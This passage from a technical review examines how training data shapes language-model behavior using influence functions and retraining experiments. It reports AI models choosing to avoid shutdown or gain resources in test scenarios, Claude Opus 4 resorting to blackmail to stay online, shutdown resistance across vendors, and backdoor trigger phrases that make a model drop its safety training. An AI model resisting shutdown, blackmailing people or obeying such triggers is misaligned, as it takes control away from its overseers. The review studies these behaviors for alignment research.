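The shutdown query also includes no alternative to the refusal. A passage that teaches a model to write emotional speech for machines might make a sad but willing "yes" more likely too. Defining $f$ as the log-probability of refusing minus the log-probability of consenting would fix this. Influence is linear in the gradient of $f$, so the new score would be the difference between the two separate scores, and passages that raise both log-probabilities equally would score zero.

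### Pretraining with and without text about AI

The direct test of imitation is to change what a model reads about AI and see whether its behavior changes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, and the runs differed only in their text about AI:

- The unfiltered model received ordinary web text.
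- The filtered model received the same text after a list of banned terms had removed most discussion of AI and of evil machines such as HAL 9000. This removed about 9 per cent of the documents, which Tice and colleagues replaced with others from the remaining data.
- The third model received the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents in which AIs choose a misaligned action, meaning one that goes against the people they work for.
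- The fourth received the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents in which AIs choose the aligned action.

The documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots. To test the models, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 short scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4.5, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. The misaligned choice always gave an AI some practical advantage, such as avoiding shutdown, gaining resources or preserving its goals. For 2,671 of the scenarios, drawn from articles and podcasts, they had generated roughly 2,800 documents of each kind describing a similar situation. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so the researchers used them to test whether the effect generalized.

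| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model gives the best support for the 2023 interpretation. Removing ordinary text about AI, including stories like the Hal scene, nearly halved the misaligned choices on the held-out questions. The experiment uses no influence estimates, so the approximations behind the corpus scans don't affect this result. But the filter also removed neutral and favorable text about AI, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stories about bad machines.

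Imitation explains the results for the misaligned documents less well. These documents raised the rate of misaligned answers by only six points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others. Perhaps the web already contains so much of this material that another 1 per cent adds little. The test may also hide some of the effect, because each question has only two choices and a model that guesses would choose the misaligned one half the time. At 45 and 51 per cent, neither model has a strong preference. The filtered model leans toward the aligned choice, and training on text about AI seems to remove that lean rather than create a strong preference for the misaligned choice.

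Adding aligned documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. These documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action, rejects it and explains why. They contain both a character to imitate and an argument, and the experiment doesn't show which the model learned from.

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the same data, about two million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time on the matched questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model pretrained on documents about aligned AIs. The model pretrained on misaligned documents was now better than the unfiltered one, which would be unexpected if the models simply imitated their training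 text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. However, some versions that added misaligned documents only near the end of pretraining stayed worse after fine-tuning.

The timing results are also relevant to influence functions, which describe small changes to a finished model. Before fine-tuning, documents added late in training had a larger effect than documents spread over the whole run, although there were only about a tenth as many. This trend was less clear after fine-tuning. Including aligned documents throughout pretraining gave 13.2 per cent misaligned choices, while adding them only in the last 1 per cent of training gave 15.2 per cent.

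Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the rates vary by chance. Each scenario is a single question with the answers supplied, and it measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which is close to asking it to imitate one. Models of this size can't carry out long tasks with tools, so the experiment doesn't test whether a more capable model would resist shutdown as part of a plan. But these models would make a good test for influence functions, because Tice and colleagues released them along with their training data. An accurate scan of the unfiltered model should find that text about AI has a large total influence on its misaligned choices. At 6.9 billion parameters, the models are small enough to run EK-FAC on a single machine.

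### Explanations for more recent models

*Alignment Pretraining* suggests that pretraining gives a model expectations about how an "AI assistant" behaves, and that fine-tuning starts from those expectations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) extends this idea, arguing that real examples of chatbots on the web are mostly well behaved, while discussion of superintelligent AI concentrates on the risk that it will turn against people. A model's expectations might therefore get worse as it becomes more like the systems in those discussions. In support, the paper cites Anthropic's research on the internal features of a Claude model. One of the features most active when someone asked the model about itself represented an AI that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity.

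Anthropic now gives a similar explanation for one of its own models. In 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail to stay online in a test scenario. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic's researchers now think the model "most likely learned" this behavior from science fiction. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a statement that the company's fine-tuning at the time made the behavior neither worse nor better.

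Anthropic words the claim more carefully than the headline version, as a belief about the cause. Tice and colleagues ran the comparison that would test this belief, but on models far smaller than Opus 4. Anthropic's account of the remedy may be more informative. It found that training Claude on demonstrations of good behavior wasn't enough, and that its best methods taught the model why the bad behavior was wrong. If the model had only been imitating characters, we might expect better characters to be enough. The result fits the success of Tice and colleagues' documents, which included the AI's reasons.

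Pretraining text also doesn't easily explain why models from different companies resist shutdown at different rates. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) discusses tests by the research organization Palisade on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The rates varied considerably, and xAI's Grok 4 resisted most often. All four companies probably train on much of the same web text, so the paper attributes the variation to training choices rather than to something all language models share. It also presents the opposing view, instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with very different goals will all tend to keep themselves running because this helps them reach those goals. A model that has a task to finish when it is told to shut down has this reason to resist, but the assistant in the 2023 dialogue did not. Imitation could therefore explain the 2023 reply without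 explaining resistance in more recent models that carry out tasks.

### Fine-tuning data with no mention of shutdown

Fine-tuning can also make a model resist shutdown, even when the data contains no stories about AI. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but cause an unrelated behavior. Resisting shutdown was one of their eight target behaviors. Each dataset had about 150 prompts with responses, and the search tested candidates by fining-tuning a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One search method rewarded data that raised the log-probability of answers showing the behavior minus that of neutral answers. Using the same kind of difference would improve the shutdown query.

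The search produced 6,575 datasets across the eight behaviors, and many of them also worked on larger models and models from other developers. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers who read the data identified a behavior it caused in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model did so in 86 per cent.

These datasets came from a search for this effect, so they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning often makes models resist shutdown. The threshold for an effect was also low. A dataset qualified if the behavior became more common than the original model's normal variation and appeared in at least three test replies. The effect may even depend on pretraining, if the fine-tuning data only brings out a character the model already learned from stories.

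The human readers' poor performance makes the corpus scans harder to interpret, because Grosse and colleagues judged whether a sequence was relevant by reading it. If people can barely predict what 150 examples will do to a model, a passage that looks unrelated to shutdown may still have influenced the reply. So the dispute over the unpaid truck, which looks irrelevant to a reader, is not necessarily an error in the estimate.

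## Retraining experiments on the examples that were flagged

Corpus scans and edited inputs both rely on the influence formula without testing it. To test it, researchers can delete or change the training examples that score highest, retrain the model, and check whether its behavior changes as predicted. Changing any training text alters a model a little, so for comparison they also retrain after making the same change to other examples, chosen at random or by a simpler method.

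These experiments change many examples at once, as does the linear datamodeling score. Computing that score involves removing random halves of the data, which tests the whole ranking, while deleting only the flagged examples tests the top of it.

Retraining comes closest to answering the question that influence functions address, but it takes a lot of computation. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained 275 models, which took about 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs. Fitting EK-FAC and computing all the influence scores took only 190 hours on a slower GPU. Their models had about 67 million parameters, and the largest model in the 2023 scans had almost 800 times as many.

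### Removing sentences that don't show the rule

Dai and colleagues studied how models learn grammar. Earlier work had found that models could often learn a construction even when every sentence that showed it was removed from the training data, so other sentences must have helped. Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find these helpful sentences, which they call indirect evidence.

The study tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ slightly, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. For example, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct, but the same sentence ending in "herself" is not. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The study covered 15 phenomena, including subject–verb agreement, reflexive pronouns, and words such as "ever" that need a negative or a question around them.

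An influence query needs a smooth function, and passing or failing a pair is not smooth. Dai and colleagues therefore used the margin between the two sentences' log-probabilities,

$$m = \log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-), \qquad \ell = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \nabla\ell = -\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m,$$

where $x^+$ is the grammatical sentence, $x^-$ is the ungrammatical one, and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. They averaged $\ell$ over 307 to 462 pairs for each phenomenon. A pair with a margin of 0 gets a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, and a pair with a margin of 5 gets 0.007. The query therefore depends mostly on pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

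Unlike the estimates of Grosse and colleagues, those of Dai and colleagues include the attention weights, divide each score by the size of the sentence's gradient, and use the empirical Fisher instead of the true Fisher. In a check on one phenomenon, the two versions of the Fisher ranked sentences almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998.

They trained five models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, varying only the initial weights. For each model and phenomenon, they used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that show the construction itself, which they call direct evidence. From the rest, they deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They then retrained from the same initial weights, with the remaining sentences in the same order, and tested the new model on pairs that were not in the query.

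For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences with matching length and word frequency. They also deleted the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores for the words in the query pairs, to test whether shared vocabulary would work as well. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence, they deleted 60,000 random sentences that gave direct evidence. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models, in per cent.

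| Phenomenon | Nothing removed | Random | Word overlap | Direct evidence | Flagged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, simple | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Subject–verb agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Subject–verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| Passive verbs | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
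| Quantifiers such as "at least" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | – | 42.0 |
| Reflexives in "It's herself who…" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | – | 6.3 |

Removing the flagged sentences reduced performance more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences with the most word overlap had little effect on almost all phenomena, so a search for shared words would not have found the text that mattered.

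The flagged sentences were also specific to their phenomenon. Removing the sentences flagged for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those flagged for another phenomenon lowered it by a median of 0.3 points. If the method had picked sentences that help with learning English in general, the two figures would be similar.

The largest losses are harder to interpret. Accuracy on the "It's herself who…" pairs fell to 6 per cent, so the retrained models nearly always preferred the ungrammatical sentence. If they had only lost the evidence for the rule, they should have been guessing, with accuracy near 50 per cent. The reversal suggests that the flagged sentences had been counteracting some other preference, perhaps for more ordinary word order. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for weakly learned phenomena, the removal may only have shifted the models'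 preferences about BLiMP's sentence templates. The held-out pairs can't rule this out because they come from the same templates. The seven phenomena on which the original models scored above 85 per cent are better evidence, and the extra loss on them was between 3 and 12 points.

The direct-evidence column doesn't show that sentences containing a construction matter less than sentences without it. Dai and colleagues chose the flagged sentences from the top of a ranking but drew the direct evidence at random. They also removed only part of the direct evidence, from 13 per cent for agreement across a prepositional phrase to 87 per cent for agreement across a relative clause. A fairer comparison would remove the highest-scoring direct evidence.

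Removing only the top 20,000 sentences was also tested for two phenomena, and it caused about 60 per cent of the extra loss from removing 60,000. The higher-ranked sentences therefore had a larger effect per sentence, as they should if the ranking is informative. But the experiment doesn't test the size of the scores, because removing a group of sentences can raise the loss a lot even if the sum of their scores predicts the increase poorly.

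### What the flagged sentences contain

Dai and colleagues set aside the direct evidence, the sentences that showed the construction under test. Across phenomena, these had made up a median of 5.7 per cent of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, and never more than 34.1 per cent, so most of the text that the method ranked highest did not show the construction.

The flagged sentences were still related to the construction. Dai and colleagues broke each rule for direct evidence into its structural conditions and measured the fraction of those conditions that each sentence met. On the 11 phenomena where this measure is informative, the flagged sentences met the conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Their word overlap with the query pairs was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences.

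For example, one set of pairs tests whether a reflexive agrees with a subject that contains a relative clause, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One of the flagged sentences, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", also has a reflexive that must agree with its subject, but it has no relative clause.

Some sentences count as indirect evidence only because of how the rules work. The rule for agreement between words like "those" and their nouns looks only for the 450 nouns in the benchmark, so a sentence with "those products" counts as indirect even though a grammarian would call it a plain example of agreement. Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample by hand, so the number of such cases is unknown.

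On average, two phenomena in the same BLiMP category also had 11.7 per cent of their flagged sentences in common, compared with 5.8 per cent for two phenomena in different categories. Grouping the phenomena by this overlap recovered three of the five categories that contain more than one phenomenon. This supports the method because the influence scores are computed without information about the categories.

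### Removing the property first

In *Under the Influence*, the researchers removed the sentences with a known property, rather than those an influence method flagged, and checked that the model lost the matching ability. They then tested whether influence methods ranked the removed sentences highest.

The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each case, they trained one model on the full text and another on the text with the sentences that had the property removed. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences evidently mattered for those. For each item, they then scored a sample of 5 million sentences by each sentence's influence on the correct answer minus its influence on the wrong one, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

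The study compares TrackStar, K-FAC and GradSim, which measures the similarity of two gradients without a curvature matrix. All three use compressed gradients scaled to length 1, so their scores only rank sentences.

The compression changes K-FAC. To avoid building full-size gradients, the researchers merged the random projection with the inverse square root of each Kronecker factor. They therefore had to damp the two factors separately and could not use EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues. On 16 test items per phenomenon, the scores had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from query batching, which Grosse and colleagues used. Query batching found slightly fewer sentences with the property than the best alternative (at most 6 points fewer). The results below therefore apply to K-FAC on compressed gradients, and a scan with full EK-FAC could return different sentences.

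The table shows the grammar results for the largest model. The last three columns give the percentage of top-ten sentences that had the property.

| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, property removed | Items tested | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
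| Limits on forming questions (wh-islands) | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC was best on all four phenomena, which supports using a curvature matrix. The exact percentages are less reliable. When the researchers judged the models by average log-probability per token instead of the total, K-FAC still came first each time, but its figure for reflexives rose from 30 to 46 per cent. Its figure for words such as "anymore" fell from 51 to 28 per cent, although only 8 items remained.

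### Influence scores against word matching

BM25 scored 100 per cent in the top ten on reflexive sentences. It matched the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse on the other two phenomena. The perfect score probably reflects word matching more than grammar. The two sentences in a reflexive pair can differ in a single word, such as "himself" or "herself", so the difference between their BM25 scores picks out sentences that contain that word.

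*Under the Influence* also tests facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. It uses only facts whose two names appear together in at least ten training sentences. The researchers removed those sentences and, for rarer names, sentences with only one of the names, then retrained the model on the filtered data. Accuracy on these facts fell surprisingly little, from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent for the model trained on general text and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia. There were only 52 and 261 facts, respectively, that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

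For those facts, at most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences for the general model contained both names, and at most 26 per cent of those for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 did worse than the best influence method, but the scoring put it at a disadvantage. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other cancels out "Paris" and favours any sentence about France. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

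Other comparisons on facts have favored BM25. Chang and colleagues found that it beat their own TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact, and *Under the Influence* cites Akyürek and colleagues, who found that BM25 beat two other attribution methods on a model fine-tuned on new facts. BM25 is probably the better place to start when looking for the passage that states a fact, since it takes far less computation. But removing the best BM25 matches barely changed the models in Dai and colleagues' experiment, which shows that finding text that matches a query is a different task from finding the text that shaped the model's behavior.

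### Influential without the expected property

In one of the two grammar studies, deleting the flagged text hurt the models. In the other, much of the flagged text lacked the property that the model needed to learn. These findings can both be true, because a model may learn from a sentence that doesn't show the construction. Dai and colleagues found both effects: most of the highest-scoring sentences lacked the construction, but removing 60,000 such sentences still lowered accuracy.

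A grammatical ability draws on several simpler ones. To choose between "themselves" and "herself", a model has to find the subject, ignore any nouns closer to the verb, and match the pronoun to the subject. Ordinary sentences give practice in each of these. According to *Under the Influence*, the reflexive in "the boy hurt himself" could get support from a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive but has a pronoun that refers to a male subject. Learning from that sentence changes some of the same parameters in a similar direction, which is what an influence score measures.

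The two studies also agree on which phenomena have more direct evidence among their top-ranked examples. For sentences with "there are", direct evidence made up 90 per cent of Dai and colleagues' top 100, and 86 per cent of K-FAC's top ten in the other study had the property. For reflexives, the figures were at most 18 per cent in Dai and colleagues' study, depending on the construction, and 30 per cent in the other. The studies used different filters, models and text, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the order makes sense. "There are" followed by a quantifier is a fixed pattern that a model can learn from examples of that pattern, whereas reflexives depend on agreement, which appears in all kinds of sentences.

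For reflexives, K-FAC's top ten contained more sentences with the property when the model had trained on less text. This resembles the trend toward abstraction in the 2023 scans.

This argument is easy to overuse, because a reader who looks hard enough can find a link between almost any two sentences. *Under the Influence* counts a sentence as partly relevant if, for example, it contains a negation without the word that requires it. The researchers chose these categories after reading the top results. They didn't delete the partly relevant sentences and retrain, so their evidence that those sentences mattered is only descriptive. Dai and colleagues ran the deletion test, but only for grammar and on one size of model.

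It is still unclear whether the sentences flagged for facts influenced the model's answers. In the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Single mentions could influence an answer, since a model that reads "France" more often is more likely to give it as an answer. But 22 per cent of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to scaling gradients to length 1, which gives a single name in a short text a lot of weight. Deleting the single-name sentences and retraining would show how many of them had influenced the model.

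### Selecting data for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it on models with billions of parameters. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

The experiments used four datasets, each half normal and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions with invented evidence, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong solutions to school math problems. After fine-tuning a model on a dataset, the researchers ranked its examples by their influence on the model's "evil" answers, deleted the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples, and fine-tuned again. Another language model then rated how evil the new model's answers were, from 0 to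 100.

Deleting the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the evil rating in every setting. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. With the insecure code, the rating was near 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected subset. This test is easier than most because half of the examples in the datasets were bad by design.

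Standard influence functions score training examples against particular answers, so details of an answer can distract them. One of the test answers encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The groups of training examples with the most influence on it concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. Kowal and colleagues therefore changed the function $f$ whose change the formula estimates. Instead of the log-probability of an answer, they used

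$$f(\theta) = \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{a}_\ell(x;\theta),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_\ell$ is the model's activation at layer $\ell$ on input $x$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction in activation space that corresponds to evil answers. The EK-FAC inverse stays the same. For the revenge answer, the most influential groups then concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. On the evil trait in the Qwen model, this version separated good from bad examples better than standard influence functions on all four datasets.

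Simpler methods often did nearly as well. The simplest, which Kowal and colleagues call a vector filter, takes the dot product of $\mathbf{v}$ with the activations on a training example and needs no gradients or curvature. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, not counting the time to fit EK-FAC. But it sometimes failed completely on the wrong math solutions, which don't look evil even though they can make the model behave that way. Influence functions are more useful in such cases because they estimate an example's effect on the parameters, whether or not the example resembles the trait.

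Kowal and colleagues also used a real dataset, OASST1, which contains human-written assistant conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8, the best result of any method. All of these evil ratings are very low on a scale of 100, so the experiment provides little evidence about preventing serious misbehavior.

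### Deleting, repeating and rewriting

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports a much weaker effect from deletion. The researchers fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 abstaining answers, then took 2.5 per cent of the data from each end of the ranking. In one "helpful" example, from the top, the assistant declines to give the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. In one "harmful" example, from the bottom, it confidently compares two pieces of music when the user had asked whether it knew them.

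The formula predicts that abstention will become more common if the helpful examples get double weight or the harmful ones are deleted, and less common after the opposite changes. But deletion and double weighting had unstable effects across the four models. They did no better than leaving the data alone, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent trend either. The paper cites two other studies in which weighting or deleting flagged examples also did little better than choosing examples at random.

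The researchers then kept the prompts of the flagged examples and replaced the responses with either abstentions or attempts to answer. This changed how often the models abstained in the intended direction in all four models, and it had a larger effect than rewriting the responses of random examples. The gains were largest for the kinds of unanswerable question that the 300 target answers covered.

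They repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests with the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where higher is better. With the data unchanged, the model scored 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | Helpful end | Harmful end | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted double | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
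| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting random examples changed the score more than deleting flagged ones, and counting the helpful examples double lowered it, but these differences are small enough to be noise. Rewriting the responses to comply had a large effect, especially for the flagged examples. But the flagged examples were not always better targets. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.346, about the same as rewriting the helpful ones (0.334) and more than rewriting the harmful ones (0.471). Rewriting the helpful examples to refuse also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and its score on a test of this fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

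K-FAC's form of the score has one factor for a layer's inputs and one for the predictions, which may explain why rewriting works at both ends of the ranking. An example usually needs similar inputs to score far from zero, and the sign then depends on its response. Replacing the response keeps the similar prompt and changes the sign. Consistent with this, when the researchers recomputed the scores with abstaining responses, the harmful examples became helpful.

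Several differences could explain why deletion had a clear effect in the other experiments. Dai and colleagues trained from scratch, so the corpus was their models' only source of grammar, and they measured a narrow preference over hundreds of similar sentence pairs. Half of each emergent-misalignment dataset was bad, so Kowal and colleagues could remove a large share of the cause. A model that starts fine-tuning may already have learned to abstain during pretraining, and the other 97.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data probably contains more examples of abstention. In that case, the flagged examples could be the most influential in the data and their total effect could still be too small to detect.

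Ruis and colleagues found that deleting highly ranked fine-tuning examples lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones, so small effects can be measurable in some settings. But if the effect in the abstention experiments were just small, it should have become easier to see at higher weights, and it did not.

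## Where the estimates fail

Corpus scans sometimes give a high rank to text with no visible connection to the query. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues filtered out sequences whose influence came from a few tokens, although they could not say whether such scores were errors.

The filter misses sequences that repeat one word throughout. It removes a sequence when the ratio of the L2 norm to the L1 norm of its token influences exceeds 2/3. If $n$ tokens share the influence equally, that ratio is $1/\sqrt n$, so more repetition lowers it. For the paperclip question, the 810-million-parameter model's top sequence was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times, and it passed the filter. With 400 equal shares, its ratio would be 0.05.

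This page's high score may be correct. If each of 400 copies of the word "paper" added only 0.002, the total would be 0.8, close to the page's score of 0.910. Training on the page again probably would make the model more likely to write "paper", and the assistant's answer uses the word "paperclips" more than once. The score could therefore be right about the page's effect on the probability of those exact words and still not help explain why the assistant proposed to defend its factory. Comparing the answer with a second one that also mentions paperclips, but plans an ordinary factory, should cancel much of this effect.

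### Examples with large gradients

An influence score is proportional to the size of the training example's gradient, so a long or strange passage can rank high for many unrelated queries. Suppose a query depends only on the first of two directions in parameter space. After the curvature correction, passage A has the gradient $(3, 30)$ and passage B has $(1, 0.2)$. The raw scores are 3 and 1, so A ranks first, even though most of its gradient lies in the direction that doesn't affect the query. If we scale both gradients to length 1, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.98.

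RelatIF (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) divides each score by the size of the parameter change that the example would cause. TrackStar and *Under the Influence* scale gradients to unit length for the same purpose, which turns the score into a cosine similarity.

The normalized score measures the share of a passage's effect that falls on the query, not the size of its effect on the query. Adding passage A to the training data would still change the answer three times as much as adding B. Normalization can also overcorrect. In the tests on facts, for example, short fragments containing a single name ranked high.

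### Circuits that span several layers

The Gauss-Newton Hessian treats a network's outputs as linear in its parameters. Grosse and colleagues write that it therefore can't model learning that requires several weight matrices to change together in a nonlinear way. Their example is the induction head, a mechanism that lets a transformer copy earlier text. When a token reappears, the mechanism finds what followed it before and predicts the same continuation. This takes attention heads in two layers, and neither helps much with copying without the other.

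The linear estimate also fails for a network with one weight in each of two layers, whose output for an input of 1 is the product $uv$. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are both 0.1 and training would raise both to 1. The output would rise by 0.99, from 0.01 to 1. The linear estimate multiplies each weight's change of 0.9 by the other weight's current value, which gives only $0.9\times0.1 + 0.9\times0.1 = 0.18$. If both weights were zero, every training example would have zero influence, even though the network could learn the task after a small random change to its weights.

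Grosse and colleagues suggest spending more computation on a better approximation of the PBRF. They cite a 2023 method by Dhawan and colleagues that measures, without linearizing the network, how far its outputs have moved, but the method works only for plain multilayer networks with one type of activation function. Even an exact PBRF would probably miss most circuit formation, because circuits that formed early in training are already present in the finished model.

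### Li and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned models

Grosse and colleagues expected fine-tuning to be harder to analyze than pretraining. Many parameter settings fit a fine-tuning set equally well, and the optimizer's path determines which one training reaches. For example, suppose the data only requires two parameters to add up to 2. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$, but from $(2,-1)$ it ends at $(2.5,-0.5)$. Influence functions use the curvature at the end point and don't model the path. When a language model is fine-tuned, the starting point also contains what the model learned in pretraining.

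Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the method on fine-tuned models and concluded that it performs poorly in most settings. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. In each of three tasks, they knew which training examples ought to be influential:

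- Finding 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones, given a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model.
- Matching a test question to training questions of the same class, such as the same emotion or the same kind of arithmetic.
- Finding the training examples that contained the same secret trigger phrase as a test prompt. Such a phrase makes the model drop its safety training.

One study compared two influence estimators, LiSSA and the faster DataInf, with a plain gradient dot product and with RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts without using gradients. The table shows the percentage of cases for Llama 2 in which the top-ranked example was of the right kind.

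| Task | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 25% of the data | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations, 10 classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
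| Trigger phrases, 1 phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Trigger phrases, 5 phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

The harmful-data result is the most damaging, because the harmful examples clearly caused the behavior. Llama 2 complied with 0.5 per cent of harmful test requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with about 90 per cent after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. Yet when harmful examples made up 8 per cent of the data, LiSSA almost never ranked one as the most influential. For an answer about insider trading, it ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

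RepSim did worse overall than this table suggests. Li and colleagues also measured how many of the 20 harmful examples appeared in the top 20. With the 8 per cent mixture, RepSim found about half of them for Llama 2 and only 16 per cent for Mistral. It also has an advantage when the right answer is text of the same kind as the query. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on only the examples each method had selected, RepSim's examples produced better models than the influence methods' examples did on the emotion and sentence-transformation tasks.

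### Why the estimates were poor

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the inverse Hessian had almost no effect. LiSSA's results nearly match those of the gradient dot product in most rows, as they would if the damped inverse were close to a constant times the identity. They argue that this happens because the Hessian has low rank, meaning that most directions have no curvature, and illustrate the argument with simulated random matrices.

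Low rank alone doesn't explain this. With a damping of 0.1, the inverse is 10 in a direction without curvature and 0.91 in a direction with a curvature of 1, so it is far from constant. But every training gradient lies entirely within the directions that have some curvature in the Gauss-Newton Hessian, so the flat directions hardly matter. The damped inverse acts like the identity on these gradients only if the damping is much larger than the curvature. Stopping LiSSA too early has the same effect as extra damping, so the settings may be responsible. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, so we can't tell from their results how it would have done.

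Their second explanation is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence. At checkpoints throughout fine-tuning, the accuracy of the influence methods was poor and unstable, while RepSim's stayed high. This fits the non-convergence gap that Bae and colleagues measured in 2022.

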